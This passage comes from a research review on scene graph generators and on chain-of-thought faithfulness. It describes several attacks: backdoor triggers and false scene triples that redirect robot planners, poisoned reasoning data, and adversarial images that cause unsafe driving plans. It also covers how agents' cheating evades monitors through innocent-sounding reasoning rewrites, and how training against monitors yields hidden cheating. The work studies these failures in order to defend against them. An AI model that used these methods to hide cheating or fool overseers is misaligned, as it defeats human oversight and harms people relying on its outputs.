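Someone with the photograph could find the error by looking at where the child and the car overlap. The car hides the child's legs, so the child must be further from the camera. Checking the labels would not reveal the error, because the picture does contain a child and a car. Checking the positions of the boxes would not reveal it either, because two flat boxes don't show which object is nearer.

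### Relations guessed from object labels

False relations often look right because object names alone are a good guide to the relation. In Visual Genome, Zellers and colleagues found that the most common relation for a given pair of labels was correct 70 percent of the time, and the five most common included the correct one 97 percent of the time. Their baseline detects objects and looks up the most common relation for each pair in a table. A version that also required the boxes to overlap recovered 26.2 percent of annotated triples in its top 50 predictions, compared with 20.7 percent for their improved version of an earlier neural network and 27.2 percent for their new network.

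The table is still hard to beat. *RelateAnything* (Neau, 2026) compared one with a new model on three image collections. The figures are percentages of correct relations, first over all pairs and then averaged over relation types, so that rare relations count as much as common ones.

| Collection | Table, all pairs | Model, all pairs | Table, average by type | Model, average by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
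| VG150 (Visual Genome) | 68.4 | 57.7 | 18.9 | 35.1 |
| PSG | 50.9 | 43.3 | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| IndoorVG | 67.9 | 57.3 | 29.8 | 38.4 |

The comparison favours the table because it had the true object labels and the model had none. Even so, a generator can evidently score well on common relations without using information about how the two objects are arranged.

Some current generators come close to doing this. Neau could reproduce 88 to 90 percent of the relations predicted by two versions of OvSGTR, a leading model, using only the object labels and a table of the model's usual predictions. The figure for Neau's model was about 69 percent. Much of this regularity is harmless because it reflects how things usually are, such as people wearing shirts.

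Neau goes further and concludes that OvSGTR's relations depend on the labels rather than the image, but the test behind this claim is unconvincing. When Neau shuffled the labels, OvSGTR's figure stayed at 85 percent, but the figure for Neau's own model, which never receives labels, also stayed at 67 percent. An unchanged figure therefore doesn't show that OvSGTR relies on the labels. The safer conclusion is that OvSGTR seldom outputs a relation that the object names wouldn't suggest.

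A language model can produce believable relations between objects without an image. In *Hallucinate, Ground, Repeat* (2025), GPT-4o received only the names of the objects in a picture and proposed up to five relations for each pair, which the researchers treated as guesses to be checked. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) cites several analyses in which even models given the image relied heavily on language patterns instead of visual evidence.

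### A backdoor for relations with cars

An attacker can exploit this by planting a relation that a reader would expect anyway. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the first study of backdoors in scene graph generators. (This is a different team from the Chang and colleagues who attacked skeletons.) Earlier attacks altered the images given to a trained model. For example, *Boosting Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Patches with Visual Relations* (2023) used a scene graph generator to design a patch that weakens the predicted relations between objects, and targeted other visual reasoning models with it.

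In Chang and colleagues' attack, the attacker trains a scene graph generator and distributes it for download. The trigger is a small green square near the bottom-left corner of the image. When the square is present, the attacker wants the generator to output "in front of" for any annotated pair whose second object is a car, so "child, behind, car" would become "child, in front of, car". The attacker doesn't need to know where the car is. Object labels, boxes and all other relations should stay unchanged.

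The researchers added the square to 530 training images, 0.7 percent of the total, and changed the relations involving cars. They also added two terms to the training loss. One raises the planted triple's rank, and the other penalises the model for producing the triple when the square is absent or the pair doesn't involve a car.

The tests covered two forms of OvSGTR and a third model, RelationFormer. The open-vocabulary form can output relations absent from its training data, while the closed form is limited to a fixed list. All figures are percentages for the top 100 triples.

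| Model | Car pairs given the planted relation, with trigger | Same, without trigger | Other relations recovered with trigger, clean model | Same, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, open | 59.0 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 17.8 |
| OvSGTR, closed | 43.3 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 36.0 |
| RelationFormer | 48.5 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 27.7 |

The backdoored model produced the planted relation with a success rate of 59 percent. That is about eight times the rate at which the clean open-vocabulary model recovered true relations with cars (7.1 percent).

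The attack removed only 4 to 8 percent of the other relations that the clean model had recovered. In the top 20 triples, the loss was 9 to 17 percent, perhaps because the planted triples pushed others down the list. These figures could understate the damage because recall doesn't count false additions. In one published example, the trigger also changed a relation with a bus.

The backdoored models performed almost normally on ordinary images. Recall fell from 19.1 to 18.8 percent for the open form of OvSGTR and from 39.4 to 37.1 percent for the closed form.

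Altering the training images alone did not produce a usable backdoor, because the closed version of OvSGTR then assigned the planted relation to 12.1 percent of car pairs whether or not the square was present. The attack therefore requires control over training, which someone who only adds bad images to a public dataset doesn't have.

With that control, the details of the trigger matter little. In the open form of OvSGTR, halving or doubling the width of the square made no difference to the success rate, while using a faint text watermark or placing the square in a randomly chosen corner lowered it by about 5 points. The attack worked about as well when the planted relation was "lying on", which is an odd relation for most objects to have with a car. The method therefore doesn't require a believable relation, though an attacker can choose one to avoid notice.

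### How a patch in the corner changes a relation elsewhere

A generator that used only the contents of the two boxes would have trouble detecting a square outside them. The models that Chang and colleagues attacked also use a summary of the whole image, which normally helps because a street or a kitchen makes some relations likelier. The representation of a pair is

r = h_s ‖ h_o ‖ h_r,

where h_s and h_o describe the subject and object, h_r is the summary of the whole image, and ‖ means that the model combines them. The square enters through h_r. Presumably h_o still tells the model whether the second object is a car, so the planted relation appears only when both signals are present.

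To test this explanation, Chang and colleagues ran each image with and without the square. They then put the summary from the run without the square into the triggered run and left everything else unchanged. The attack's success, after subtracting false alarms on clean images, fell from 59.0 and 43.3 percent to zero in the two forms of OvSGTR and from 43.8 to 1.0 percent in RelationFormer. Mixing the two summaries in different proportions weakened the attack gradually. In the open form of OvSGTR, the square received 0.17 percent of the summary's attention in the clean model and 7.7 percent in the backdoored one.

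This is good evidence that the trained backdoors used the summary, but removing the summary would not necessarily prevent an attack. When the researchers also kept the trigger out of the summary during training, the attack almost disappeared in the open form of OvSGTR. It remained strong in the closed form, though the model became less accurate. In RelationFormer, both the attack and the model's accuracy remained largely intact. The trigger evidently affected the output of those last two models without passing through the summary.

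Chang and colleagues did not test a defence that a user could deploy. Swapping the summaries requires a copy of the same image without the trigger, and a user who had one would not need the defence.

### Damaged images and misled planners

Ordinary damage to an image can also corrupt its graph. *HiKER-SGG* (2024) introduced a version of Visual Genome with 20 kinds of corruption, such as blur, rain and smoke, and *Towards Unbiased and Robust Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Generation and Anticipation* (2024) ran similar tests on video. *Robo-SGG* (Lv, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the corrupted photographs for a recent generator, DPL. Its recall, averaged over relation types, fell only from 25.5 percent on clean images to 24.5 percent on corrupted ones when it was given the correct boxes and labels, but from 12.8 to 4.8 percent when it had to find the objects itself. Lv and colleagues'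 improvement raised that last figure only to 5.1 percent.

The apparent robustness in the first result may arise because DPL chose relations mainly from the labels and boxes, which the corruption could not affect. An overseer should therefore be wary of a relation score that hardly changes when the picture gets worse.

False records in a scene description can redirect a robot's plan. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked robot planners that receive a text description of their surroundings, including objects, spatial relations and reports on earlier actions. They altered a few of these records but not the user's instruction. Across three simulated environments, the plan adopted the attacker's goal in an average of 99 percent of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 97 percent with Qwen-3.6-Plus and 79 percent with GPT-5.6-luna. The simulated robot achieved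 that goal in only 46 to 48 percent of cases, because many plans failed for practical reasons such as an object being out of reach. These rates cover only tasks that the planner had completed correctly without an attack. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, those made up 25 to 69 percent of tasks, depending on the environment.

The false triples worked best when they were consistent with one another. In one set of tests, removing the consistency requirement reduced the attack's success rate at the planning stage from 100 to 37.5 percent. A check for contradictions may therefore stop a careless attacker, but it will not catch a consistent set of false triples.

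Liu and colleagues altered the text directly, and in their one trial with a real robot they wrote the description of the room by hand. Chang and colleagues attacked the graph through the image but did not connect it to a planner or a question-answering system. Together, the studies make the reversing-car example credible, but neither shows a patch in a photograph leading to a harmful action.

### Checking relations against the image

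One automatic check compares each relation with the positions of the two objects' bounding boxes. Neau used it to filter relations that a vision-language model had written for a training set, and it rejected 11.3 percent. The check can catch a cup described as "in" a bowl when their boxes are apart. However, it accepted "person wearing tent" because the two boxes overlapped, and it would accept the child in front of the car for the same reason.

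Another option is to have a separate model check each triple against the photograph. Neau tested a vision-language model in this role by replacing some relations with others from the same image. The model accepted 13.5 percent of the replacements in one format and 20.1 percent in another, though the real error rate could be lower because some replacements may have been true. It also rejected more than half of the top ten relations from each of the two generators it assessed. A false relation is therefore a poor sign of tampering, since ordinary graphs seem to contain many of them.

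Neither Neau nor Chang and colleagues asked people to judge altered graphs, so we can't infer from their results how often a human reader would notice a planted relation, with or without the photograph.

In *CAGE-SGG*, Guang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a predicted relation depends on the relevant parts of the image. In their example, a generator reports "cup on table" because cups are usually on tables, although a person is holding this one. The method removes the evidence the relation needs, such as the supporting table, and checks that the relation's score falls. It also changes irrelevant parts of the image, such as the background, and checks that the score stays about the same.

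This test could in principle expose the backdoor. Replacing the background would remove the green square, and the score for "in front of" should drop even though the child and the car have not moved. Guang and colleagues did not try the test on a backdoored model. They report that only 12.8 percent of their model's confident relations failed it, but they had trained the model to pass tests of this kind, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of its relations were true.

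A more direct check for the child and the car is to estimate each object's distance from the camera with a separate depth model and compare which is closer with the stated relation. The depth model would have to come from a different source than the generator, because otherwise the same attacker might have corrupted both.

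## Chain-of-thought that misstates what produced the answer

A reader who has the photograph can check whether the child is behind the car. Written reasoning is harder to check because it also describes how the model reached its answer, and the input doesn't show whether that description is right. Every sentence in a chain-of-thought can be true even if the answer depended on something the text omits.

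### Text that the model can use or ignore

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, including the question and any reasoning already written. The head of a concept bottleneck computes its output from the concepts z alone, as y = f(z). A language model instead writes reasoning z with probability P(z | x), where x is the question, and then gives an answer y with probability P(y | x, z). So the answer can come from the reasoning, directly from the question, or from both.

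*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes what a strict bottleneck would require of a driving model. If someone changed "keep lane" to "turn right" in the model's reasoning, the car would have to turn right, whatever its cameras showed.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest treating chain-of-thought as a learned representation, like the numerical ones inside the network. Training shapes it to help produce high-reward outputs. A monitor uses the same text for a different purpose, predicting misbehaviour, and succeeds only if the text happens to contain the information it needs. Because the text is in ordinary language, it is easy to mistake for a complete account.

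Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. They plant something that should influence the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it, or they change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question. The experimenter asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, which is wrong. If the model now answers B, the hint probably changed its mind, and faithful reasoning would mention the professor. The faithfulness rate is

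(switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, and found that the cues influenced models' answers without being mentioned in their explanations.

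Anthropic's April 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint and multiple-choice questions from two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Models that learned to exploit hints through reward-based training mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

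Young repeated the experiment on 12 openly available models, the newest from early 2026, with 498 questions. The five hints that added text to the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young scored these cases with two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table gives the percentage of cases each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

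| What the hint claims | Claude judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap is probably large for the professor hint because the word search counted any mention of a professor's opinion, while the Claude judge looked for reasoning that depended on it. A model can mention the professor, set the opinion aside and then give other reasons for the same answer. Such reasoning is unfaithful, but a monitor reading it would at least see that the hint was there.

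The rates also varied between models. By the Claude judge's count, they ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7 percent. Model size explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its figure in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and Young's higher numbers don't show that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. Comparisons within the study are fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than the older QwQ-32B (68.3 against 56.3 percent).

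Young also compared the reasoning with the reply that a user sees. By a rough word count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of cases and the reply in 28.6 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they know, but the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, an overseer who sees only the reply misses most mentions of the hint.

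A model choosing among four options sometimes switches to the hinted one for reasons other than the hint, so some apparent successes may be accidents. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance, and by keeping only questions the model answers correctly without the hint.

### Cutting and replacing the reasoning

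Lanham and colleagues took the second approach in 2023. They cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. Young summarises their main finding as being that results varied widely between tasks.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that removing a model's written reasoning and inserting mistakes into it measure different things. The model didn't need the reasoning if it gives the same answer without it. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the reasoning can influence the model, whether or not the model needed it.

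*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Substituting incorrect reasoning changed answers more often. On a task about spotting anachronisms, it changed more than half of each model's answers, even though reasoning improved accuracy less on this task than on any other. An attacker can therefore corrupt an answer through reasoning text that the model did not need.

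Cutting reasoning short may also disrupt a model simply because the text stops abruptly. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene, controls for this by replacing the missing part with neutral text of the same length. The content of the reasoning still affected the decisions, but only modestly.

How much the written reasoning matters depends on the task. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes cutting the reasoning of eight openly available models at the point where they seemed to have settled on an answer. The remaining reasoning was mostly padding on tasks with simple answers, but it included real work on tasks that required more computation. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the written text.

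Neither test can show that a piece of reasoning is complete. A model may need its written reasoning to do the algebra, and that reasoning may still omit that a hint indicated which result to reach.

### Steps that look important and steps that matter

Even when the reasoning as a whole affects the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step in models' solutions to maths problems. They stopped the model before a step, let it finish the solution 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

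A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on its final answer. The second, similar remark led it to find a sign error and raised its chance of answering correctly from about 52 to 94 percent.

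Only about 2 percent of steps were consequential in the main tests, which used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Other language models, acting as judges, were poor at identifying these steps from the text. The best scored about a ninth of what the noise in the measurements allowed. Training the judges helped, but mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Among the half percent of steps that the stronger trained judges rated most important, 55 to 60 percent were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 percent when it was right. Wrong solutions may be easier to judge because a model often goes wrong in the last step, where it states its answer.

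All the judges were language models, so the study doesn't measure how well people would do. A step with no advantage may still be necessary to the solution. If the model would have worked out the same result whenever it continued, writing it down doesn't change the model's odds of solving the problem.

For the same reason, one of Du and colleagues' conclusions goes too far. With the model's extended reasoning mode on, 61 percent of solutions had a better-than-even chance of being correct from the first step onwards, up from 24 percent, and they infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began writing. But they measured that chance by letting the model finish its reasoning, so a model that reliably works out the answer while writing would get the same figure. Cutting the reasoning off and demanding an immediate answer would distinguish the two explanations.

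They also combined their measure with a hint test. The model judged 100 personal stories in which most readers had thought the author was in the wrong, and the hint suggested the opposite. The model agreed with the suggested verdict 37 percent of the time without the hint and 95 percent with it. With the hint, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 percent, so the model usually reached the same verdict whatever it went on to write. Reasoning that mentions the hint passes the usual test, but on this evidence the rest of the reasoning may still have had little effect on the verdict.

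### Poisoned reasoning

An outside attacker can exploit the same dependence on text that the experimenters used to learn about the model. BadChain, published in 2024, showed that corrupted worked examples in a prompt can plant a backdoor in a model's reasoning without changing the model itself. ShadowCoT later planted one through training data whose reasoning looks coherent but leads to a wrong conclusion. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) describes both attacks and notes that training examples with wrong answers are comparatively easy to find, because a developer can check the answers.

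Their own attack removes that clue. They altered only the reasoning in some training examples, not the questions or the correct answers. In one case, altered reasoning in organic chemistry problems made the trained model recommend a particular product when asked about online privacy, a subject absent from the training data. Other versions introduced conceptual errors or security flaws in code. In tests on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on the targeted subjects.

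The trained models also improved by 10 to 15 percent on three standard benchmarks, presumably because most of the reasoning was sound, so a developer who relied on those results would have judged the dataset to be good. Every label in it is correct, so a label audit would not expose the altered examples, though a careful one might find the wrong labels that Lai and colleagues needed to plant their backdoor in concept models. Filtering out statistically unusual text did not help. Language models that rated the reasoning for consistency found many of the altered examples, but only at settings that would also discard a large share of the clean ones.

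### Robots and vehicles that write before acting

Some robots write a short plan before they move, so that a person can read and correct it. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the plan controls the movement. They used a simulated robot arm running DeepThinkVLA, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into reasoning and then movements. On ten tabletop tasks, they replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

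| Instruction | Reasoning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Altered to name the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the lost success, so the text influences the movement. But Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that correct reasoning would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 points of normal, and it fell 38 points short. The instruction evidently still affected the movement without going through the reasoning. In three other sets of tasks, where the goal depended less on language, false reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

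The evidence comes from one model in simulation, and inserting the text changed its format slightly, which may have affected the size of the results. Still, anyone who can correct the robot by editing its reasoning can also misdirect it that way. An attacker may not need access to the text. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAP* that a patterned object in view, such as a tablecloth, can redirect a robot's reasoning and then its action, so that it hands someone a knife instead of an apple.

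In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that an overseer could not notice by reading the model's reasoning. They studied Alpamayo, a driving model that writes a one-sentence rationale and plans the next 6.4 seconds of movement from the same internal state. In 52.6 percent of 154 recorded traffic scenes, small changes to the camera images turned a collision-free plan into one that would hit something, but left the rationale the same word for word. When the changes were confined to a patch in the forward camera's view, but were ten times larger per pixel, the figure was 35.1 percent. For a cruder attack that targeted only the action, it was 4.55 percent.

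These were white-box attacks on digital images, and the collisions were with recorded vehicles that could not brake or swerve, so the figures measure unsafe plans rather than crashes. They still show a bypass in a system whose text would look normal to any reader.

The rationales carried little information even without an attack. Across 1,181 clips, Alpamayo wrote only 258 different ones. The most common, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared with planned movements of 10 to 208 metres. A language model that read only the rationale was right in 84.3 percent of clips about whether the car would stop, but always guessing that it wouldn't would have been right in 75.5 percent.

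Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after training that rewarded better driving. In the 200 cases an annotator examined, the planned path often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Better driving is therefore poor evidence that the stated reasons produced the plan.

### How innocent reasoning affects a monitor

Readable reasoning can also mislead the program that monitors it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that a monitor may accept a rationalisation even when nobody meant to deceive it. Brodsky's Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (September 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

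Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, measured this kind of failure in records of AI agents doing programming tasks, including 1,095 in which the agent cheated by passing the automatic check without doing the intended work. An automated monitor read each record and gave it a suspicion score. A cheat counted as caught if it scored higher than about 95 percent of honest records. A monitor that saw only the agent's commands caught about 77 percent of the cheats. To catch the other 23 percent, a monitor also needed the agent's reasoning.

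The researchers then had another model rewrite the reasoning to sound well-intentioned, without changing any commands or their results. In the cases that depended on reasoning, the monitor's catch rate fell from 96.2 to 3.8 percent. On a random sample of all the cheats, it fell from 98 to 73 percent, so a developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the near-total failure in the cases that depended on reasoning. Rewording the reasoning without making it sound well-intentioned lowered the catch rate only from 91 to 85 percent.

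The fall to 3.8 percent is less surprising than it sounds, because Shiromani and Richter had selected cases that this monitor missed when it saw only the commands. Removing the incriminating text was bound to hurt detection in those cases. The other cases, where the commands alone were enough to catch the cheat, provide stronger evidence that innocent-sounding reasoning actively misleads the monitor. About 8 percent of them escaped detection after the rewrite.

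They also gave the monitor various kinds of help with the cases that depended on reasoning. The table shows the percentage caught.

| Help given to the monitor | Original reasoning | Innocent rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 3 |
| Instruction to look for superficial work | 94 | 10 |
| Instruction to ignore the reasoning and judge the commands | 88 | 4 |
| Warning with two examples of such rewrites | 89 | 20 |
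| A genuine solution for comparison | not reported | 48 |

The third row shows that the monitor did not follow its instruction. The commands were identical in both columns, so a monitor that ignored the reasoning would have caught the same number each time. A developer who wants a judgement based on actions alone should withhold the reasoning from the monitor.

Comparing the reasoning with the commands didn't help either, because the rewrites described the commands accurately and misled only about their purpose. Giving the monitor a true solution helped most, because it didn't depend on the agent's account, but the monitor still missed half the cheats.

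Agents working live escaped detection much less often. Shiromani and Richter told three models to cheat and to describe their work innocently. The monitor caught all 127 successful cheats, and still caught 124 after the researchers applied their own rewrite. Nearly all the cheats were visible in the commands. The monitor was also stricter here, wrongly flagging 8 percent of honest records for two of the models and 26 percent for GPT-5.4. The near-total failure therefore happened only with rewritten records, and a developer would have to count those cases separately to notice it.

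### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor, which needs only enough evidence to justify a closer look, not a full account of why the model acted. Incriminating text is strong evidence, but its absence does little to rule out a problem. Suppose a monitor reviews 200 answers, of which a hint influenced 100. If a quarter of those 100 mention the hint as a reason, and none of the others do, the monitor finds 25 influenced answers without a false alarm. But the hint also influenced 75 of the remaining 175 answers, or 43 percent, which is only slightly below the 50 percent the monitor began with.

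Misbehavior is easier to detect on long tasks, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly has more chances to reveal it. If each occasion independently had a 25 percent chance of leaving a trace, the probability of at least one trace in ten occasions would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 percent. At 2 percent per occasion, the probability is only 18 percent. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a model that has learned to leave something out will probably do so every time.

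Hard tasks also help monitoring. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an experiment in which models had to solve difficult science questions while disguising their reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not evade the monitor without losing significant accuracy. But the questions were hard enough that the models needed to write out their work. Following a hint or taking a shortcut in a programming task needs little or no written reasoning, which is why hint tests and Shiromani and Richter's cheats give a more pessimistic picture.

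Real incidents so far support optimism about monitoring. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that AI systems that recently hacked other companies or pursued other unapproved goals left substantial evidence in their reasoning and in system logs. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although stopping the run took two and a half hours. The record of such incidents is necessarily incomplete, because an agent that left no evidence would not appear in it. Rein also warns that the evidence helps only as long as agents cannot tamper with the systems that record it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitors rely on are already weakening.

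## Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning

A developer can train a model against a monitor by reducing the model's reward whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. This is meant to train misbehaviour away, but it also favours a model that misbehaves and writes reasoning the monitor doesn't flag.

### What the penalty rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. With a monitor involved, the score becomes

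R = task reward − λ × monitor flag,

where the flag is 1 if the monitor objects to the reasoning and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the task is to write a program that passes a test, and λ = 1. Honest work often fails, so it earns 0.4 on average, and the monitor never flags it. Cheating, for instance by copying the expected answer into the program, always earns 1 before the penalty. If the monitor flags 90 percent of cheats, cheating earns 0.1 on average, less than honest work. If the model words its reasoning so that the monitor flags 20 percent, cheating earns 0.8 on average, twice as much as honest work.

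At this setting, cheating earns more reward than honesty whenever the monitor catches less than 60 percent of cheats. With λ = 0.5, cheating earns more even if the monitor catches every cheat, because a flagged cheat still earns 0.5. With λ = 3, it earns more only if the monitor catches less than 20 percent. A larger penalty makes honesty the best strategy even against weaker monitors, but it also makes concealment more valuable. The difference in reward between a cheat flagged 20 percent of the time and one flagged 90 percent of the time is 0.7 × λ, so tripling λ triples this gap.

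Whether a model learns to work honestly or to cheat without being flagged depends partly on which attempts it happens to make. Many training methods score several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that beat the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which five are honest and earn 0.4 each, two are flagged cheats that earn 0, and one is an unflagged cheat that earns 1. The average is 0.375, so the honest attempts beat it by 0.025 and the unflagged cheat beats it by 0.625. Training therefore mostly reinforces the unflagged cheat. If that attempt had been honest, the average would have been 0.3, and training would have favoured honest work. Two runs with the same settings could therefore produce models that behave very differently.

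### Evidence that fades faster than the cheating

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model that could cheat on coding tasks, basing part of its reward on a monitor that read its reasoning. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning but continued to cheat. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, summarise the finding as visible evidence disappearing faster than the behaviour.

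A developer in this position has lost a way to detect cheating. The model also cheated before the penalty, but its reasoning showed it. Now the developer has to rely on monitoring the model's actions, which catches less.

Later studies mostly support Baker and colleagues, though some add conditions. According to Zhou and Tao, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases by whether the reward for the text and the reward for the outcome agree, are unrelated or conflict. When the two rewards conflict, as in the example above, the model can stop discussing the unwanted behaviour but continue it. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to defeat a monitor makes the model harder to monitor even when its task accuracy stays the same.

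How much feedback the model gets also seems to matter. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes asking the model to rewrite records of cheating so that the company's training monitor would be less likely to detect them. After one attempt, the monitor still detected every tested cheat often enough to rate it as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasons between them, about 40 percent of the cheats fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against this monitor, but a developer who did train against its monitor would give the model far more than 50 attempts.

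### The same low score, with and without cheating

Zhou and Tao tested whether a low monitor score at the end of training shows that the penalty worked. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on programming problems. The model could see one test for each problem, and its reward depended on passing that test. The researchers kept further tests hidden and counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. People reviewed 126 such programs from a run without a monitor and found that 82 percent hard-coded the visible test's answer.

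Two of Zhou and Tao's monitors cut the reasoning short, one at five points and the other only at a quarter of the way through. The model answers several times from the part that remains, and the monitor measures how often those answers match the model's final answer. An early match is suspicious here because the cheat needs no reasoning. A third monitor reads the network's internal activity. All three told cheating from honest work moderately well on existing records. A fourth, a language model that read the reasoning and the program, did no better than chance, so they left it out of training. Their experiment therefore extends Baker and colleagues' question to other monitors rather than repeating the original test.

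They trained three models with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

| Monitor in the reward | Programs that cheated at the end, by run | Monitor's typical final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 98% | Not applicable |
| Internal activity | 95%, 96%, 97% | Almost 0 in every run |
| Five cuts | 16%, 88%, 94% | 0 in every run |
| One cut | 9%, 13%, 93% | 0 in every run |

A developer who looked only at the last column would have judged all nine runs successful. With one cut, the run that cheated most had the lowest average score. The models that cheated had learned to write early reasoning that no longer revealed the answer, but their finished programs still contained the cheat.

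The internal monitor failed for a more mundane reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it on the end of the program, but during training the software read it after an extra question and answer, where its score was close to zero from the first recorded step. Those three models were in effect training without a monitor, though the low score looked like a good result.

Every monitored run began with a mixture of honest and dishonest programs, and most switched to almost constant cheating between steps 28 and 96. The three runs with 9 to 16 percent cheating had not switched when training ended at step 120, but they might have done so later, so their lower rates may not mean that the penalty worked. Three runs per monitor are also too few to rank the methods, as Zhou and Tao acknowledge.

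The most encouraging result comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) built the coding environment that Zhou and Tao adapted, and trained models against deception detectors that read internal activity. Zhou and Tao report that some settings produced hidden cheating and others produced honest models. The models were honest when the detector's penalty was large enough and the developer also applied a strong *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from what it was before this training. Zhou and Tao used a very weak KL penalty, so their results come from the conditions in which hidden cheating is most common. Training against a monitor can evidently succeed, but these successes involved detectors of internal activity, and it's an open question whether the same settings would work for a monitor that reads text.

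### Models that learned substitute wording

When a penalty removes a subject from a model's reasoning, the model may have stopped using the written text for that subject, which is a bypass. Or it may still be using the text, but in words the monitor doesn't recognise, which is hidden content, as in leaking concept scores and the CycleGAN maps. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) set out to show that such penalties can lead to hidden content.

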